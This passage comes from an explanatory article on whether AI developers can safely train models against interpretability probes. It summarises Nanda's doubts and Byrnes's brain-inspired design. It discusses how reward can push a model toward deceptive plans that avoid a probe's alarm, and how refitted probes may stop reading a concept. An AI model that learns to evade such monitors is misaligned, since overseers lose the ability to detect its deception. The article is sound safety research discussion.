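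Nanda also doubts that inspecting internals is yet a reliable enough test to be worth protecting. He says there is no lie detector he trusts, and he considers it experimental to use interpretability in audits of new models. This weakens both the case for keeping internals out of training today and the case for trusting a reward based on them.

He worries more about probes that developers refit during training than about fixed ones. A model trained against a fixed probe may stop triggering it, but developers can probably fit a new one afterwards. Repeated refitting might produce a model that no similar probe can read. Fel and colleagues saw this in a small artificial network, where frequent refitting left a concept that linear probes couldn't detect but a nonlinear probe could. In their harmfulness experiments, however, a refitted linear probe still worked after training, even when the researchers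 had refitted the probe throughout.

The debate began partly as criticism of Goodfire, which some people believed was planning to help leading AI companies train on internals. Nanda didn't think this was its main plan. He also thought early adoption was unlikely because those companies' training systems would be hard to change. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be easier than he had suggested.

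### Reading beliefs without changing them

Byrnes hopes to avoid the problem by copying the human brain. In his account, the brain's reward system responds to a person's beliefs, so it in effect reads the internals of a learned model.

He thinks this doesn't ruin the reading because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change to predict events better. Desires change in response to reward. In a simplified version, the beliefs about a plan form a list of numbers b, and desires are a list of weights w that give the plan a value:

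value = w · b

The reward system reads b but uses the reward only to adjust w. This lowers the value of a plan that involves hurting a friend without changing the belief that the plan would hurt the friend. In an ordinary language model, the same weights affect both beliefs and values, so a reward meant to change what the model pursues can also change how it represents the facts.

Byrnes's design removes the activation term of the gradient for beliefs. He first concluded that reward would create no gradient that directly undermined the reading, but added a correction on 13 February 2026. Suppose the system can already form one deceptive plan that triggers an alarm and another that doesn't. If it tries the plan that avoids the alarm, the higher reward makes it more likely to repeat that plan. It might also reach that plan gradually, through plans that only partly avoid the alarm. This effect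 comes from the sampling term, which remains when beliefs and desires are separated.

Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that the system's beliefs don't already allow. He doesn't claim it would make an AI system safe, and says it may be unworkable. People can also understand that somebody is upset while avoiding the thoughts and situations that would make them feel upset themselves.

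The design also needs a way to separate beliefs from desires in an artificial network. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to send updates from a probe-based reward only to the weights responsible for desires. Developers would have to find such weights in a trained model or create the separation during pretraining. The commenter wasn't sure that such weights exist, or that a model designed to have them could compete with ordinary ones.
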